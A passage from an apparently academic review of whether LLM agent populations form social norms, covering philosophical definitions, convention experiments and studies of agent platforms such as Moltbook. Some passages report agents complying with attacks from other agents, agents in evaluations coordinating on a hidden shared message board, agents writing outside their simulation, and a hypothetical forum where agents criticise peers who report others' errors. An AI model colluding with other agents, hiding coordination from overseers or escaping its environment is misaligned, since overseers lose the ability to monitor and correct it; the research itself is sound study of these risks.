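Gilbert, by contrast, thinks that a joint commitment by itself gives each party an obligation to the others, even if what they agreed to do is wicked. She does not regard this obligation as moral, and other considerations can outweigh it. So two people who plan a robbery together owe each other something, in her sense, although neither ought to go through with it.

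Philosophers of language have a related dispute. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most accept that a word's meaning makes some uses of it correct and others incorrect. They disagree about whether it also determines what speakers ought to say. Someone who calls a tomato blue has used the word "blue" incorrectly, but may have had a good reason to lie.

On the forum, a reply can follow the group's rule and still be the wrong one to post. If the Spanish thread comes from someone who reads no English and urgently needs to find a hospital, an agent should break the rule and answer in Spanish instead of English.

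## Tests that tell a norm from other regularities

Some of these accounts can't be applied to the forum agents until we know whether a language model can hold attitudes. Researchers who study animals have the same difficulty. In one experiment, researchers gave groups of vervet monkeys pink and blue corn, and one colour tasted bitter. The monkeys kept avoiding that colour after the bitterness had gone, and their young picked up the habit. Monkeys that moved to a group with the opposite habit tended to switch. Whether these groups had a norm depends on what a norm requires, and theorists disagree about that. Some look for a mental representation of a rule, others for a feeling of obligation, and others for an ability to think in terms of "we".

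*In search of animal normativity* (Westra, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2024) proposes identifying norms by what happens in the group and investigating the psychology afterwards. It points out that a similar dispute held up research on animal culture in the 1990s, when sceptics insisted that culture requires teaching and imitation. The field progressed once researchers began to look for behaviour that animals learn from one another by any means.

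Their basic concept is the normative regularity, "a socially maintained pattern of behavioural conformity within a community". The reactions that maintain a pattern can be punishments or rewards, and nobody has to intend them as either. For example, if animals simply avoid companions whose behaviour surprises them, those who behave differently are already at a disadvantage.

Researchers can test for social maintenance by comparing how bystanders treat those who conform and those who don't, and by checking whether individuals conform more when others are watching. Westra and colleagues say it is unclear whether the monkeys' preference was socially maintained, so it could be a norm or mere copying.

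### Adapting the definition to machines

Anagnou and Salge use this framework for artificial agents and add a requirement of their own. They define a norm as a pattern that meets three criteria:

1. It is a regularity in the behaviour of a community.
2. The community maintains it socially.
3. It is one of several regularities that communities in similar environments could have reached.

They break social maintenance into parts that a researcher can measure. Agents must be able to influence one another. They must also have stakes, where an agent has a stake in something if it acts differently when that thing is under threat. Finally, they must be able to affect one another's stakes through reward or punishment.

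Two agents' actions can be correlated without either agent influencing the other. Suppose both read the same random number each morning and say Q if it is even and M if it is odd. Anyone who hears one agent knows what the other will say, so their actions share one bit of information. But if a researcher makes the first agent say M when the number is even, the second still says Q. Anagnou and Salge therefore recommend that researchers who can intervene measure how much one agent's action changes another's. This matters for copies of one model, because their common training can correlate their actions much as the random number does here.

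### The three tests

The definition leads to a procedure that researchers can run on any group:

1. **Regularity.** Measure whether behaviour becomes more uniform across the group. If it doesn't, there is nothing to explain.
2. **Social maintenance.** Remove the means by which members affect one another's stakes, and see whether the regularity disappears. If it does, the members were maintaining it. If it persists and this community never maintained it, the pattern is either an emulated regularity or *environmental scaffolding*, which means that the surroundings produce it.
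3. **Multiple equilibria.** Run the group many times under similar conditions, and see whether different runs settle on different patterns. If they always end in the same place, the pattern is *social scaffolding*: members do push one another towards it, but the structure of their interaction allows only one result.

Older research on artificial agents often used only something like the first test. According to Anagnou and Salge, researchers said a norm had emerged once a set share of the population had adopted a behaviour, and the share they chose ranged from 35 to 100 per cent.

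The second test makes an exception for norms that a community keeps following after enforcement ends, such as waiting for the green signal at an empty crossing.

### Water holes and ski runs

If all the animals in a dry landscape drink at one water hole, their behaviour is regular but fails the second test, because an animal that had never met another would drink there too. The same is true of agents that independently work out the best response to a fixed environment, since none of them is affected by whether the others do the same.

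In many real cases, people have both practical and social reasons to conform. Westra and Andrews, in *A pluralistic framework for the psychology of norms* (2022), describe a ski hill where skiers are supposed to stay on the marked runs. The runs lead to the lifts and the car park, and leaving them risks an avalanche or a long walk back. Skiers who leave them may also get dirty looks or a scolding from the ski patrol.

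A yes-or-no version of the second test would probably misjudge this case. Without the patrol and the dirty looks, most skiers would still keep to the runs, so the pattern would look like environmental scaffolding. Measuring how far conformity falls when the sanctions stop would be more informative.

### The race for speed

Anagnou and Salge take their main example of social scaffolding from Budish, Cramton and Shim's 2015 study of high-frequency trading. When a price changes in one market, the first firm to act on the change in another takes the profit, so firms spend heavily to be a few milliseconds faster. A dedicated fibre-optic cable cut the round trip for a message between Chicago and New York from 16 to 13 milliseconds. Microwave links then made the cable obsolete by cutting the trip to 8.5 milliseconds, close to the minimum of just under 8 for light travelling in a straight line.

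Without competitors, no firm would pay for such speed, so the pressure is social and the race passes the second test. It fails the third, because every market of this kind ends up in the same race. An agreement among all the firms to hold back would last only until one of them invested. Firms also have no way to punish a rival for being fast. A large enough fine might create a second stable outcome, as the fine for defecting did in the prisoner's dilemma.

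The race stops if the market collects orders over short intervals and executes each batch together, because arriving slightly earlier then brings little advantage. But that changes the rules of the market, so it doesn't show that firms could have settled on a slower pace under the old ones.

### Sharecropping terms

A sharecropper pays the landowner with part of the harvest. This spreads the risk between them where crops often fail, which helps to explain why such contracts are common, but not how they divide the crop. Anagnou and Salge cite survey data from more than 300 Indian villages, which the economist H. Peyton Young discussed in 1996. Almost everyone within a village used the same terms, but the terms differed between villages, even those with similar soil, rainfall and sizes of landholding.

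Other village studies also typically find that shares cluster around a few values and vary little within a village, according to *The Terms of Agricultural Contracts* (2016). The paper raises the question of whether this uniformity would disappear if one looked at what the parties really earn. For instance, a tenant with a smaller share of the crop might pay less towards the seed.

The villages work like natural reruns, and on the stated terms they pass the third test. There is much less evidence that the terms are socially maintained. Uniform terms alone don't show what happens to a landowner who offers an unusual split, and people might just be copying the arrangement they know best.

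### Verdicts on the experiments

Anagnou and Salge count the conformity that Zhu and colleagues observed as a regularity but not a norm, because the study used invented participants, which leaves nothing for the second test to remove.

They judge the shared letter in Ashery and colleagues' game to be a norm because the agents converge on it, each agent can raise or lower its partner's score, and different runs end on different letters. They add that the letter passes the third test only weakly, because groups are strongly biased towards some letters.

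The second part of this verdict is open to doubt. The points give agents a means to affect one another, but social maintenance also requires that the agents conform because of them. To test that, someone would have to remove the points and see whether the agents still converged. They might, since De Marzo and colleagues' groups reached agreement without any reward. In that case the letter would spread by copying, which Westra and colleagues do not count as social maintenance. Anagnou and Salge acknowledge that most published studies were not designed to run the second and third tests.

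In Köster and colleagues' study, agents learned to punish any agent that had eaten a harmless but forbidden berry. If they could no longer punish one another by firing, they would have no reason to avoid the berry, so the taboo should pass the second test. But the researchers chose which berry was forbidden, so no rerun could have produced a taboo on a different one, and by the third test the taboo is social scaffolding.

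*NormGym* (2026) is a test environment in which a newcomer has to work out a community's hidden rule. It defines a norm as a public classification of behaviour as permissible or impermissible, backed by sanctions that others can observe. This definition would include the taboo, and it applies whether or not the community could have ended up with another rule.

### Can a norm stop being one when the group grows?

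Flint and colleagues found that above a certain size, all groups that reach agreement settle on the same word. Anagnou and Salge accept that, by their definition, the same kind of convention is therefore a norm in a small population and social scaffolding in a large one.

The change is gradual. Flint and colleagues had GPT-4o agents choose between "White" and "African" in populations of four sizes. From the smallest size to the largest, 62.6, 72.0, 98.1 and 100 per cent of groups settled on "African". At the third size, a researcher who ran the game 20 times would have a 68 per cent chance (0.981²⁰) of seeing "African" every time, and could wrongly conclude that no other outcome was possible. With 100 runs, the chance of seeing only "African" would fall to about 15 per cent.

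A measure of degree avoids the problem. O'Connor (2020), in *Measuring Conventionality*, argues that conventions are more or less arbitrary, depending on how far the solution could have been otherwise, and proposes measuring this with information theory. One simple measure of this kind is the entropy of the outcome,

H = −Σ p log₂ p,

where p is the probability of each outcome. For two words it runs from 1 bit, when both are equally likely, to 0, when the result is certain. The four populations score 0.95, 0.86, 0.14 and 0 bits. On this measure the convention becomes less arbitrary as the group grows, and there is no particular size at which it abruptly stops being a norm.

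The yes-or-no verdict is also odd because population size changes so little for the members. An agent in a population of 10,000 has the same five-meeting memory as one in a population of 24 and loses the same 50 points for a mismatch. Anagnou and Salge treat the two cases differently because, in the large population, anyone who knows the model and the pair of words can predict the outcome without knowing the group's history. The agents' inherited preferences determine the word, much as the rules of the market determine the race for speed.

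This reasoning depends on where the groups start. Flint and colleagues' runs all began with empty memories, and for some pairs the losing word would also be stable in a large population that already used it. A word's basin of attraction is the range of starting points from which a group ends up using that word. Empty memories lie in the winning word's basin. Ashery and colleagues suggest using the basin of attraction to describe how strong a convention is.

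Anagnou and Salge exclude alternatives that a group could maintain but would never reach from similar starting conditions. That is hard to reconcile with their own example of driving on the left or right, because they say each country's choice depended on historical precedent, and countries did not all start from the same conditions. *Normative Feeling* (2024), which gives an earlier version of the definition, requires several equilibria only when "environmental conditions are kept constant", and a group's past is not part of its environment in the way that rainfall is.

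If the third test allows groups to start from different histories, a large population can pass it whenever both words are stable. The population fails only if every starting point leads to the same word. The results on population size therefore show that rerunning a group from empty memories is too narrow a test for arbitrariness. They don't refute the idea that norms are partly arbitrary.

Philosophical definitions of convention differ on whether a word that wins every time counts as one. Lewis required only that people would prefer to conform to a rival regularity if nearly everyone else did, which can be true in a population of any size. Ruth Millikan, as quoted in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024), wrote that conventional patterns exist rather than others "owing only to historical accident". Such a word does not fit her description,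 even if agents use it because their partners did.

### Norms that every society would reach

A rule against killing other members of the group is one of the clearest examples of a norm, but the third criterion excludes it if every society would arrive at it. The same problem would arise for prohibitions of incest and battery, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Normativity* (2026) mentions as possible universal features of human norms.

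A defender of the test could describe the rule in more detail. Societies that all forbid murder have disagreed about duelling, execution and killing in self-defence, so each society's particular rule is one of many. But then the verdict depends on how the rule is described. In the letter game, the same agents would have a norm if their rule is "say Q", which is one of several possible outcomes, and social scaffolding if it is "say what your partner says", which is the outcome in every group that converges.

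Westra and colleagues avoid this problem by not requiring variation between communities. They count incest taboos as normative regularities even if every human community has them, and reserve "communal" for regularities that distinguish one community from another. But this makes their basic category very broad. It appears to include the race for speed, and it certainly includes the marching of Mormon crickets.

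These crickets form bands up to 10 kilometres long when the local supply of protein and salt runs out. Other crickets are the remaining source of both, so each one chases the cricket in front and flees from the one behind. A cricket that stops marching risks being eaten. Westra and Andrews accept that this is a normative regularity, and argue that people are uncomfortable with this because they assume norms require thoughts about rules.

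The broad category seems the better starting point, and the third criterion can pick out one kind of norm within it. Researchers can then record how much a pattern varies between similar groups without having to deny that a rule against killing is a norm.

### Stakes that the experimenter supplies

Anagnou and Salge's objection to built-in stakes also applies to their second test. If researchers supply both the points and the means to change another agent's score, the setup may guarantee a pass.

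They accept that such studies show only that LLM agents can sustain a norm. Experiments on people often specify payoffs too, but researchers already know a good deal about what people care about outside the laboratory. An LLM agent that buys supplies for a firm might have instructions to "get a good deal" and also tend to help the seller's agent, with no score for either. Its behaviour would depend on which it treated as more important, which a table of payoffs would not show.

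One proposed test compares groups that have explicit payoffs with groups whose instructions leave the agents to judge what is at stake. An agent in the second kind of group might be told only that it is in a Japanese listening bar, where people go to hear records. Researchers could also compare models before and after fine-tuning to find out which stage of training a stake came from.

The results of an early attempt are hard to interpret. Takata, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) placed GPT-4o agents in a simulation of the El Farol Bar problem, a puzzle about a bar that is pleasant only when it is not too crowded. The prompt included neither payoffs nor any statement that the agents wanted to go to the bar. The agents began to use shared hashtags, which the researchers described as an emergent norm. Anagnou and Salge point out that the prompt named the bar, so the model may have recognised the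 puzzle. Shortening the name to "Bar" made no difference, but the model could still have recognised the situation.

An agent's apology is poor evidence that it accepts a rule, and no better evidence that it has a stake in anything. Anagnou and Salge conclude that if harsher sanctions produce longer apologies but the same behaviour, the sanctions aren't affecting anything the agent has a stake in. They therefore insist on measuring conformity in actions.

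### Does behaviour show what counts as a mistake?

In a hypothetical town, a few residents rob anyone they see carrying cash, so nearly everyone pays by card. The residents can influence one another, they have a stake in their money, and the robbers can take it. If the robberies stopped, people would carry cash again, and people in similar towns without robbers have always carried it. The habit appears to pass all three tests, yet nobody in the town thinks carrying cash is wrong.

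Hart similarly argued that a gunman's victim is obliged to hand over the money but has no obligation to. Leibo and colleagues observe that once a practice is established, people see departures from it as errors, which usually reflect badly on whoever makes them. Someone who loses cash to a robber has been unlucky or careless, but has not broken a rule.

Some researchers would deal with such cases by requiring punishment from third parties. A bystander who has lost nothing is more likely to be reacting to the broken rule than to a personal grievance. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the clearest animal example is a species of cleaner fish that eats parasites off larger fish. Males chase away females that bite the larger fish's mucus instead. Even this example is imperfect, because the male may be protecting his own next meal.

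Westra and colleagues reject the requirement. Retaliation by the victim can sustain a pattern just as well, and the Encyclopedia notes evidence that people are less eager to punish on behalf of strangers than earlier experiments suggested. Westra and colleagues would probably have to accept the habit of paying by card as a normative regularity. Anagnou and Salge can reply that their tests are only the first step, and that researchers distinguish fear of robbers from respect for a rule in the second, when they investigate what produces the pattern. This division is reasonable, but it means that passing the tests does not establish that a group has a standard of correctness.

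The tests also leave open which rule a group has. On the forum where every thread had been in English, all three tests would give the same result for "use English" and "match the thread's language". Westra and Andrews borrow Dennett's idea of a real pattern, one that supports reliable predictions whatever mechanism produces it. They write that once researchers have found such a pattern, "the pattern is the social norm", and that there need be no deeper question about whether the norm exists. When nobody has broken a norm, they suggest asking how members would react if someone did. Researchers could post a Spanish thread and see which replies the other agents punish. The agents' reactions would show what the group enforces, though not, for a philosopher like Brandom, whether the group was right to enforce it.

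### Between Durkheim and Weber

Like Durkheim, Westra and colleagues look for norms in groups rather than individuals. They say that only a group can have a social norm, so researchers cannot settle whether a species has norms by testing animals one at a time, as they do to find out whether it can count. The second test is close to an experiment on Durkheim's distinction between the general and the collective. When members can no longer reward or punish one another, a habit they merely have in common should survive, while one that depends on social pressure should weaken.

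Westra and Andrews class normative regularities as cultural attractors, the statistical clusters that form when many people's interactions push behaviour in similar directions. An attractor has no causal power of its own, so Westra and Andrews do not treat the norm as a force acting on the group's members. Researchers explain an attractor through individuals' minds and surroundings. An individualist could accept all of this and still agree that the norm is a fact about the group. A researcher can also detect the norm as a regularity without deciding whether the group is anything more than its members.

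## Norms among agents on open platforms

Evidence about norms outside the laboratory comes mostly from records of what agents wrote, because nobody can rerun a public website from its first day, or stop its members from reacting to one another, to see what changes. Much of this evidence concerns Moltbook, a Reddit-style site for AI agents that opened on 28 January 2026. Agents post, comment, vote and create topical communities called submolts. People can read the site but are meant to take part only through their agents.

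### How agents post on Moltbook

Agents usually reach Moltbook through OpenClaw, an open-source program that keeps an agent running on its owner's computer. Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026), in *Form Without Function*, describe how this works:

1. The owner installs Moltbook as a "skill", a text file of instructions.
2. The file tells the agent to add Moltbook to its heartbeat, a checklist that OpenClaw runs every 30 minutes by default.
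3. At each check, the agent downloads another file from Moltbook's server and follows it, which may mean reading the feed, commenting or posting.

The agent registers itself, and its owner confirms the account by email and a post on X. The owner can also describe the agent's personality in a separate file.

Agents on Moltbook all download the same instructions, so they have a lot in common before they meet. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Ning Li (2026) traced one apparent custom to those instructions. In the site's first days, 17.2 per cent of posts referred to an owner in words like "my human". Moltbook's skill file had suggested that agents share "something you helped your human with today".

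More than 150,000 agents registered within 72 hours of Moltbook's launch. The security firm Wiz then discovered that the site's database was unprotected and that about 17,000 human accounts were behind the 1.5 million agents Moltbook claimed. The site went offline for about 44 hours and returned on 3 February. Most of the early agents soon stopped posting. Of the 53,809 that had posted or commented at least five times, 92.7 per cent had stopped before Zerhoudi and colleagues' 40-day study ended in March.

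The October 2026 revision of *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, by De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026), covers more than 4 million posts and 19 million comments from about 185,000 active agents on Moltbook. Activity and popularity on the site follow many of the same statistical patterns as in human online communities. For example, a few accounts produce a large share of the activity, but such patterns can arise without any norms.

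### Who directs the agents?

Ning Li used the timing of posts to estimate how many agents acted on their own. An agent that acts only on its heartbeat should post at fairly even intervals, whereas a person can prompt an agent at any moment. For each account, Li calculated the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the gaps between posts divided by the average gap. Gaps of 4, 5, 4 and 3 hours give a coefficient of 0.18, while gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours, which have the same average, give 1.30.

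| Coefficient of variation | Li's reading | Share of 9,838 accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Autonomous | 15.3% |
| 0.5 to 1.0 | Unclear | 29.9% |
| Above 1.0 | Influenced by a person | 54.8% |

Li also looked for the first account to post about each of six topics that had made the site famous, including claims of consciousness and a mock religion called Crustafarianism. None of the six started with a clearly autonomous account. This casts doubt on the claim in Zhang, Mei and colleagues' *Agents in the Wild* (2026) that agents spontaneously developed the religion, with its 50 communities and five tenets, within days.

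The method has its own weaknesses. Li's main check on it uses the shutdown, after which owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7 per cent had irregular timing, compared with 36.9 per cent overall, and Li concludes that human-operated agents returned first. But Li also reports that the autonomous share jumped to 47.9 per cent in the days after the restart, and attributes this to autonomous agents not needing manual reconnection, which contradicts the first explanation. Promotional wording and other signs of human involvement in the posts also showed no association with timing.

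Software can also act at irregular intervals. Zerhoudi and colleagues examined the 100 most active accounts that were still running at the end of their study, counting comments as well as posts. They classed 99 as irregular, and the typical gap between actions was less than four minutes, which suggests scripts working in bursts. An uneven schedule doesn't prove that a person was involved, so the 54.8 per cent is better understood as the share of accounts whose independence is in doubt. Even an agent that acts on a regular schedule is following instructions that people wrote.

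### Recurring templates

In *MoltNet*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) make the most direct claim that Moltbook has norms. They collected 1,044,201 posts by 148,335 agents from the site's first month and selected the 189 submolts with at least 100 posts. They converted each post into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then grouped similar posts into clusters. A language model read the ten posts closest to each cluster's centre and judged whether they showed a clear norm. It classified 406 of the 861 clusters as showing one, and 130 of the submolts (68.8 per cent) had at least one such cluster.

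The ten posts at the centre of a cluster resemble one another by construction, so finding a pattern in them is not very surprising. Feng and colleagues checked the judge against posts about mbc-20, a scheme for creating and trading tokens on Moltbook. These posts contain a fixed string of code that a simple search can detect, and the judge identified clusters of them almost perfectly. This shows that the judge can recognise a rigid format, but not that members of a submolt treat the format as required. Token posts made up 57.2 per cent of the dataset, and their clusters also counted as norms, though many agents regarded the posts as spam.

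### Objections to intruding posts

Those complaints are better evidence. On 9 February alone, agents published 356,389 token posts, 96 per cent of everything posted that day. Feng and colleagues searched 160 submolts unrelated to tokens for posts that discussed the flood in ordinary language. They found 886, of which 305 were complaints. One agent wrote that "every other post is mbc-20 mint spam".

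Complaints appeared in 21 of the 47 submolts that had received token posts (45 per cent) and in 30 of the other 113 (27 per cent). Feng and colleagues interpret the complaints in the second group as enforcement across community boundaries. In the previous section's terms, these agents might be bystanders reacting to a broken rule. However, agents also read a feed that draws on the whole site. One complained that 90 per cent of its feed was code, and such an agent is objecting to something that affects it directly.

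Complaints about spam are also very common in the forums from which language models learn. The agents may have reproduced these complaints without any group of agents maintaining a rule against spam, which would make the complaints an emulated regularity. Feng and colleagues do not show that the agents' complaints led anyone to post fewer tokens. Many of the accounts posting tokens may have been simple scripts that never read the complaints.

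### Warnings about risky instructions

Manik and Wang (2026), in *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook*, studied how agents respond when another agent tells them to do something. This matters for safety because an OpenClaw agent can run commands on its owner's computer. They analysed 39,026 posts and 5,712 comments by 14,490 agents. A post counted as "action-inducing" if it contained any word or phrase from a list that included "run", "must" and "how to", and 18.4 per cent of posts did. A comment counted as norm enforcement if it contained a warning such as "unsafe", "risky" or "don't do this".

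Most comments were neither endorsements nor warnings. But warnings made up a larger share of replies to action-inducing posts than of replies to other posts, while endorsements made up a slightly smaller share. Hostile replies were rare for both kinds of post. Manik and Wang conclude that the agents regulate one another selectively.

The word lists make this hard to assess. "I use two models" would count as action-inducing, and "this is less risky than it looks" would count as a warning. Posts with instructions may also be about computer security more often, in which case their replies would mention risk whether or not anyone disapproved. Real warnings may have come from safety training, which teaches models to caution users about dangerous commands in much the same way. Manik and Wang acknowledge that they had no data on whether any agent followed the instructions, so they could not tell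 whether the warnings stopped any agent from doing so.

Agents did not reliably defend themselves against deliberate attacks. Zhang and colleagues studied nine days of data from 27,269 agents and found that 7.5 per cent of responses to attacks were defensive, 4.9 per cent complied, and 17 per cent treated the attack as a philosophical question. The attacks received about six times the score of ordinary posts, so if votes are a sanction, they encouraged attacks.

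### Do agents adapt to the group?

Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, looked for changes in what agents posted. They define AI socialisation as adaptation in an agent's behaviour that comes from sustained interaction in an AI-only society, beyond any drift that would have happened anyway. Like Feng and colleagues, they represented each post as a list of numbers, so that posts with similar meanings lie close together.

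Most agents with at least ten posts changed only modestly between the first half of their posts and the second, and the most active changed least. The changes had no common direction, and agents were as likely to move away from the site's average post as towards it.

A further test looked at votes. The researchers took ten of an agent's posts, picked out the most and least popular 30 per cent, and checked whether its next ten posts moved towards the popular ones and away from the unpopular ones. With d for distance, their score was

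NP = [d(next, unpopular) − d(current, unpopular)] − [d(next, popular) − d(current, popular)].

For example, if an agent's distance from its unpopular posts rises from 0.30 to 0.34 and its distance from its popular posts falls from 0.30 to 0.27, the score is 0.04 + 0.03 = 0.07. The actual scores clustered around zero and looked almost the same when the researchers shuffled the votes at random. Commenting on a post also had no measurable effect on the commenter's writing, which over the next 20 posts moved no closer to that post than to a random one from the same day.

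Feng and colleagues, who measured the number of posts rather than their content, report that agents do respond to votes. Popular agents in particular published more after their most upvoted post than before it. Both results could be true if praise makes an agent post more of the same. But the before-and-after comparison is weak evidence that praise was the cause, because an agent whose most upvoted post happened to come early would have published more after it anyway.

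Li, Li and Zhou suggest that an agent's output depends on its model or initial prompt rather than on its society. Their data show little adaptation but do not identify the cause. An agent's public description of itself seems to explain very little of what it posts. Feng and colleagues compared agents' descriptions with their posts and comments and found an average similarity of 0.476 after a week. When descriptions were paired at random with other agents' posts and comments, the similarity was typically 0.491.

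The Maryland tests would also miss some kinds of norm. Feng and colleagues found that 85.6 per cent of agents took part in only one submolt, so an agent could conform closely to its own community without moving towards the average of the whole site. An agent could also have adapted by reading the feed before its first post, and the first and second halves of its record would then look alike.

The year-long study of another AI-only site, Chirper.ai, reached a more positive conclusion. Macy and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics*, analysed 7 million posts and interactions among 32,000 agents. They found both homophily, the tendency of similar agents to form ties, and social influence between agents. The two are hard to separate in observational data, since connected agents may have become alike through influence or been alike to begin with.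 Macy and colleagues also tested a way to reduce harmful posts, which relied on reminding each agent to avoid them rather than on other agents' reactions.

### Would a sanction reach anyone?

Disapproval can maintain a pattern of behaviour only if it reaches the agent that departed from the pattern. On Moltbook it often seems not to. In 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments, Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 91.4 per cent of authors never commented in their own threads, and that in 85.6 per cent of threads no comment received a reply. An author might read a rebuke without answering it, but there is little sign of exchanges in which one agent objects and another apologises or argues back.

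Other studies found much the same. Reciprocity, the share of interactions in which the other agent responds in kind, was 1.1 per cent in Ning Li's data, 2.9 per cent in Feng and colleagues', 3.3 per cent in Zerhoudi and colleagues' and 4.1 per cent in Zhang and colleagues'. The samples and periods differ, but all four figures are far below the 20 to 60 per cent that these papers cite for human networks. Zhang and colleagues also found that about half the comments were copies of a template and that 47.3 per cent of submolts became inactive within an hour.

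Agents could sanction each other through votes without conversation, but they rarely downvoted anything. Downvotes on posts amounted to 0.6 per cent of upvotes, and only 1,084 of the 6.7 million comments received a downvote. On Reddit, 10 to 20 per cent of votes are downvotes.

Upvotes had little visible effect on what agents posted on Moltbook. Ning Li found that posts following the skill file's suggestions averaged 38 upvotes, compared with 8 for others, but only 2.5 per cent of posts followed the suggestions. If approval maintained norms there, many agents should have taken them up.

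Changes to the platform's files had a much clearer effect. Zerhoudi and colleagues used archived copies to identify six changes in the instructions and compared behaviour before and after them. Limits on how often agents could post worked at once. Advice such as "upvote good posts" had no effect until Moltbook made it a step in the checklist that agents run. Agents that had ignored the advice then all began to follow it because of this change. This is environmental scaffolding, described in the previous section as a regularity that the surroundings produce.

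### Names that spread

Better evidence for conventions comes from the expressions agents invent. *Sharp transition towards shared vocabularies in multi-agent systems* (Baronchelli, 2026) describes examples from Emergence World, an experiment in which eight small groups of agents ran for days or weeks. In one population, agents began to call independent reviewers "cold hands". In another, "the ledger remembers" came to mean that an agent's past actions would count against it. Nobody had told the agents to invent expressions or rewarded them for it.

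Baronchelli also points to an incident involving Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Investigators from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, reported that agents running in OpenAI's evaluations had found a shared message board and developed shorthand and rules to coordinate their work.

In *AI agents in the wild spontaneously develop shared vocabularies* (December 2026), Baronchelli and colleagues tracked such names through 2,557,395 messages by 44,845 agents or accounts. The messages came from eight simulated towns, 40 grid worlds and a public social network. Agents in every setting coined many names, but few became shared.

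Agents that were more exposed to a name were more likely to adopt it, and adoption was highest near the agent that had coined it. In the towns and on the social network, agents adopted shorter names more often than longer ones. The names that spread across a town within hours mostly referred to tools and proposals, which several agents would need to discuss. After agents in one town tried to write outside their simulation, a burst of new names followed.

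These patterns alone would not rule out shared training as an explanation. If every agent's model favoured the same short name for a tool, many agents would adopt it wherever they were. In the follow-up experiments, however, agents introduced labels even for objects with no distinguishing features, so nothing about an object could have suggested its name. Independent populations then settled on different conventions. This result meets the test for multiple equilibria, and an inherited preference common to all the agents cannot explain it by itself.

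A shared name is a convention, but it may not be a norm. Agents have reason enough to adopt the local name because it makes them easier to understand. To tell whether it is a norm, researchers would need to check if agents correct a member that uses a different name even when they understand the name.

### Newcomers on a wiki

The thought experiment about replacing agents one at a time left open whether newcomers to real groups adapt. *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild* (2026) offers some evidence from a public wiki where agents had to choose usernames with no guidance in their task. They built names such as OpenAIResearchHelperMay08 out of short pieces. The 1,201 names contained 4,128 pieces in total, but only 256 different ones.

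Newcomers chose names in proportions that closely matched the names they could see. If six of the last 30 names included "Scout", about one newcomer in five also used it. The match was mainly with recent names. In a statistical model that included the last 30 names and the 30 before them, the last 30 had a weight of 0.83 and the earlier 30 had a weight of 0.19.

Copying may not explain the whole match. The piece "Sep" appears in 96 names, and agents that arrived in September could have added the month independently. Agents with the same model and a similar task might also arrive together and choose similar names without copying. But the study's simple copying model reproduces the turnover of names well. In this model, a newcomer usually copies each piece of its name from a recent name and occasionally invents one. The same model describes changing fashions in human first names.

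Wiki newcomers adapt to the group, but in a way that lets the pattern drift. In the thought experiment, a newcomer adopted whichever name the majority used, so the population returned to Q after a chance departure from it. Wiki newcomers instead copy names in proportion to their recent use. If "Scout" rises by chance from 20 to 25 per cent of recent names, about 25 per cent of the next newcomers will use it, and nothing pulls the share back. Earlier members influence later ones, but the group does not react in a way that keeps anyone to a particular name.

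### How the findings fit together

The studies that seem to disagree about whether agents on open platforms have norms mostly measure different things. Feng and colleagues and Manik and Wang recorded what agents wrote about other agents' behaviour, while Li, Li and Zhou recorded whether agents' own posts changed. Agents can complain about spam while the spammers carry on. On Leibo and colleagues' account, there can still be a norm against spam if the complaining itself follows a widespread convention. On an account that requires the group to maintain the behaviour, unheeded complaints are not enough.

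Agents can also share templates while interacting very little. If a thousand agents download the same file, their posts will look alike even if none of them reads the others' posts. The names are a different case, because separate populations would not diverge if the file or the model determined which names they used. The names also arose under more favourable conditions, since agents in the towns lived alongside one another and had tools and plans to discuss, while the typical Moltbook agent comments on a stranger's post and moves on.

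Memory may matter as well, but researchers disagree about what Moltbook agents remember. Li, Li and Zhou list the site as one where agents have their own memory, whereas Zerhoudi and colleagues say they keep none between sessions. An agent that forgets a rebuke before its next post cannot learn from it. It could still adapt to the current feed, which would look like conformity even though the agent had not changed in any lasting way.

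### What would show constraint?

Durkheim's criterion of constraint requires the group to resist members that depart from a pattern, not just that members behave alike. Suppose a submolt's members start every post with a one-line summary and object when someone leaves it out. Moltbook could deliver these objections to a random half of the offenders and withhold them from the rest. If the agents that received objections wrote summaries more often afterwards, while the others did not, the objections would have changed their behaviour.

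Agents that changed after an objection might simply have learned the format. To separate information from disapproval, researchers could send some offenders a neutral notice that posts here usually begin with a summary. If objections worked better than the notice, the agents would be responding to disapproval itself. Researchers should then follow them into later threads where nobody objects, because an agent that complies only while it can see a rebuke may just be agreeing with the last thing it read. In the removal test, researchers would suspend replies and votes in some submolts to see whether the summaries disappear.

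The agents should run on the same model with the same instructions, and their owners would have to leave them alone during the experiment. Otherwise an owner who saw the complaints might edit the agent's instructions, and the agent would start writing summaries because the owner had given in to the group.

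## What the answer changes in design, law and responsibility

In the earlier example, agents on a forum criticise any agent that reports another's errors. Suppose the operator wants agents to report errors again. If the pattern is just the sum of individual dispositions, the operator can retrain the model until a test agent reports errors, then install the new version everywhere. If it is a fact about the group, testing one agent alone may reveal nothing, because no other agents are there to criticise it. A retrained agent may also stop reporting errors once it joins the others.

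Neither approach is safe if the operator follows it literally. In Flint and colleagues' experiments, an agent's first choice poorly predicted the word its group eventually settled on, but its responses to every possible memory were enough to predict that word. Testing agents individually can therefore work if the tests measure how agents react to one another.

Ferrarotti, Campedelli and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI collective behavior needs an interactionist paradigm*, express this formally. Let hᵢ be the internal state of agent i, eᵢ what it observes of its surroundings, and dᵢ what it receives from other agents. Then

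hᵢ(t + 1) = fᵢ(eᵢ, dᵢ), with (d₁, …, dₙ) = φ(h₁(t), …, hₙ(t)).

The function fᵢ describes how one agent responds, and φ describes who receives what from whom. A test of a single agent measures fᵢ on messages the tester chose, but in deployment the messages come from other agents through φ. A developer can change fᵢ by retraining the model, while a platform operator can change φ without changing the model. Nobody can list every response of an agent that reads long threads, so the operator has to test such agents in groups.

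Retraining may also fail if the old pattern is still on record. In the earlier thought experiment, newcomers picked up Q from agents whose records contained it. Similarly, if an operator installs a new model but keeps the forum's archive, the new agents can still read all the old criticism.

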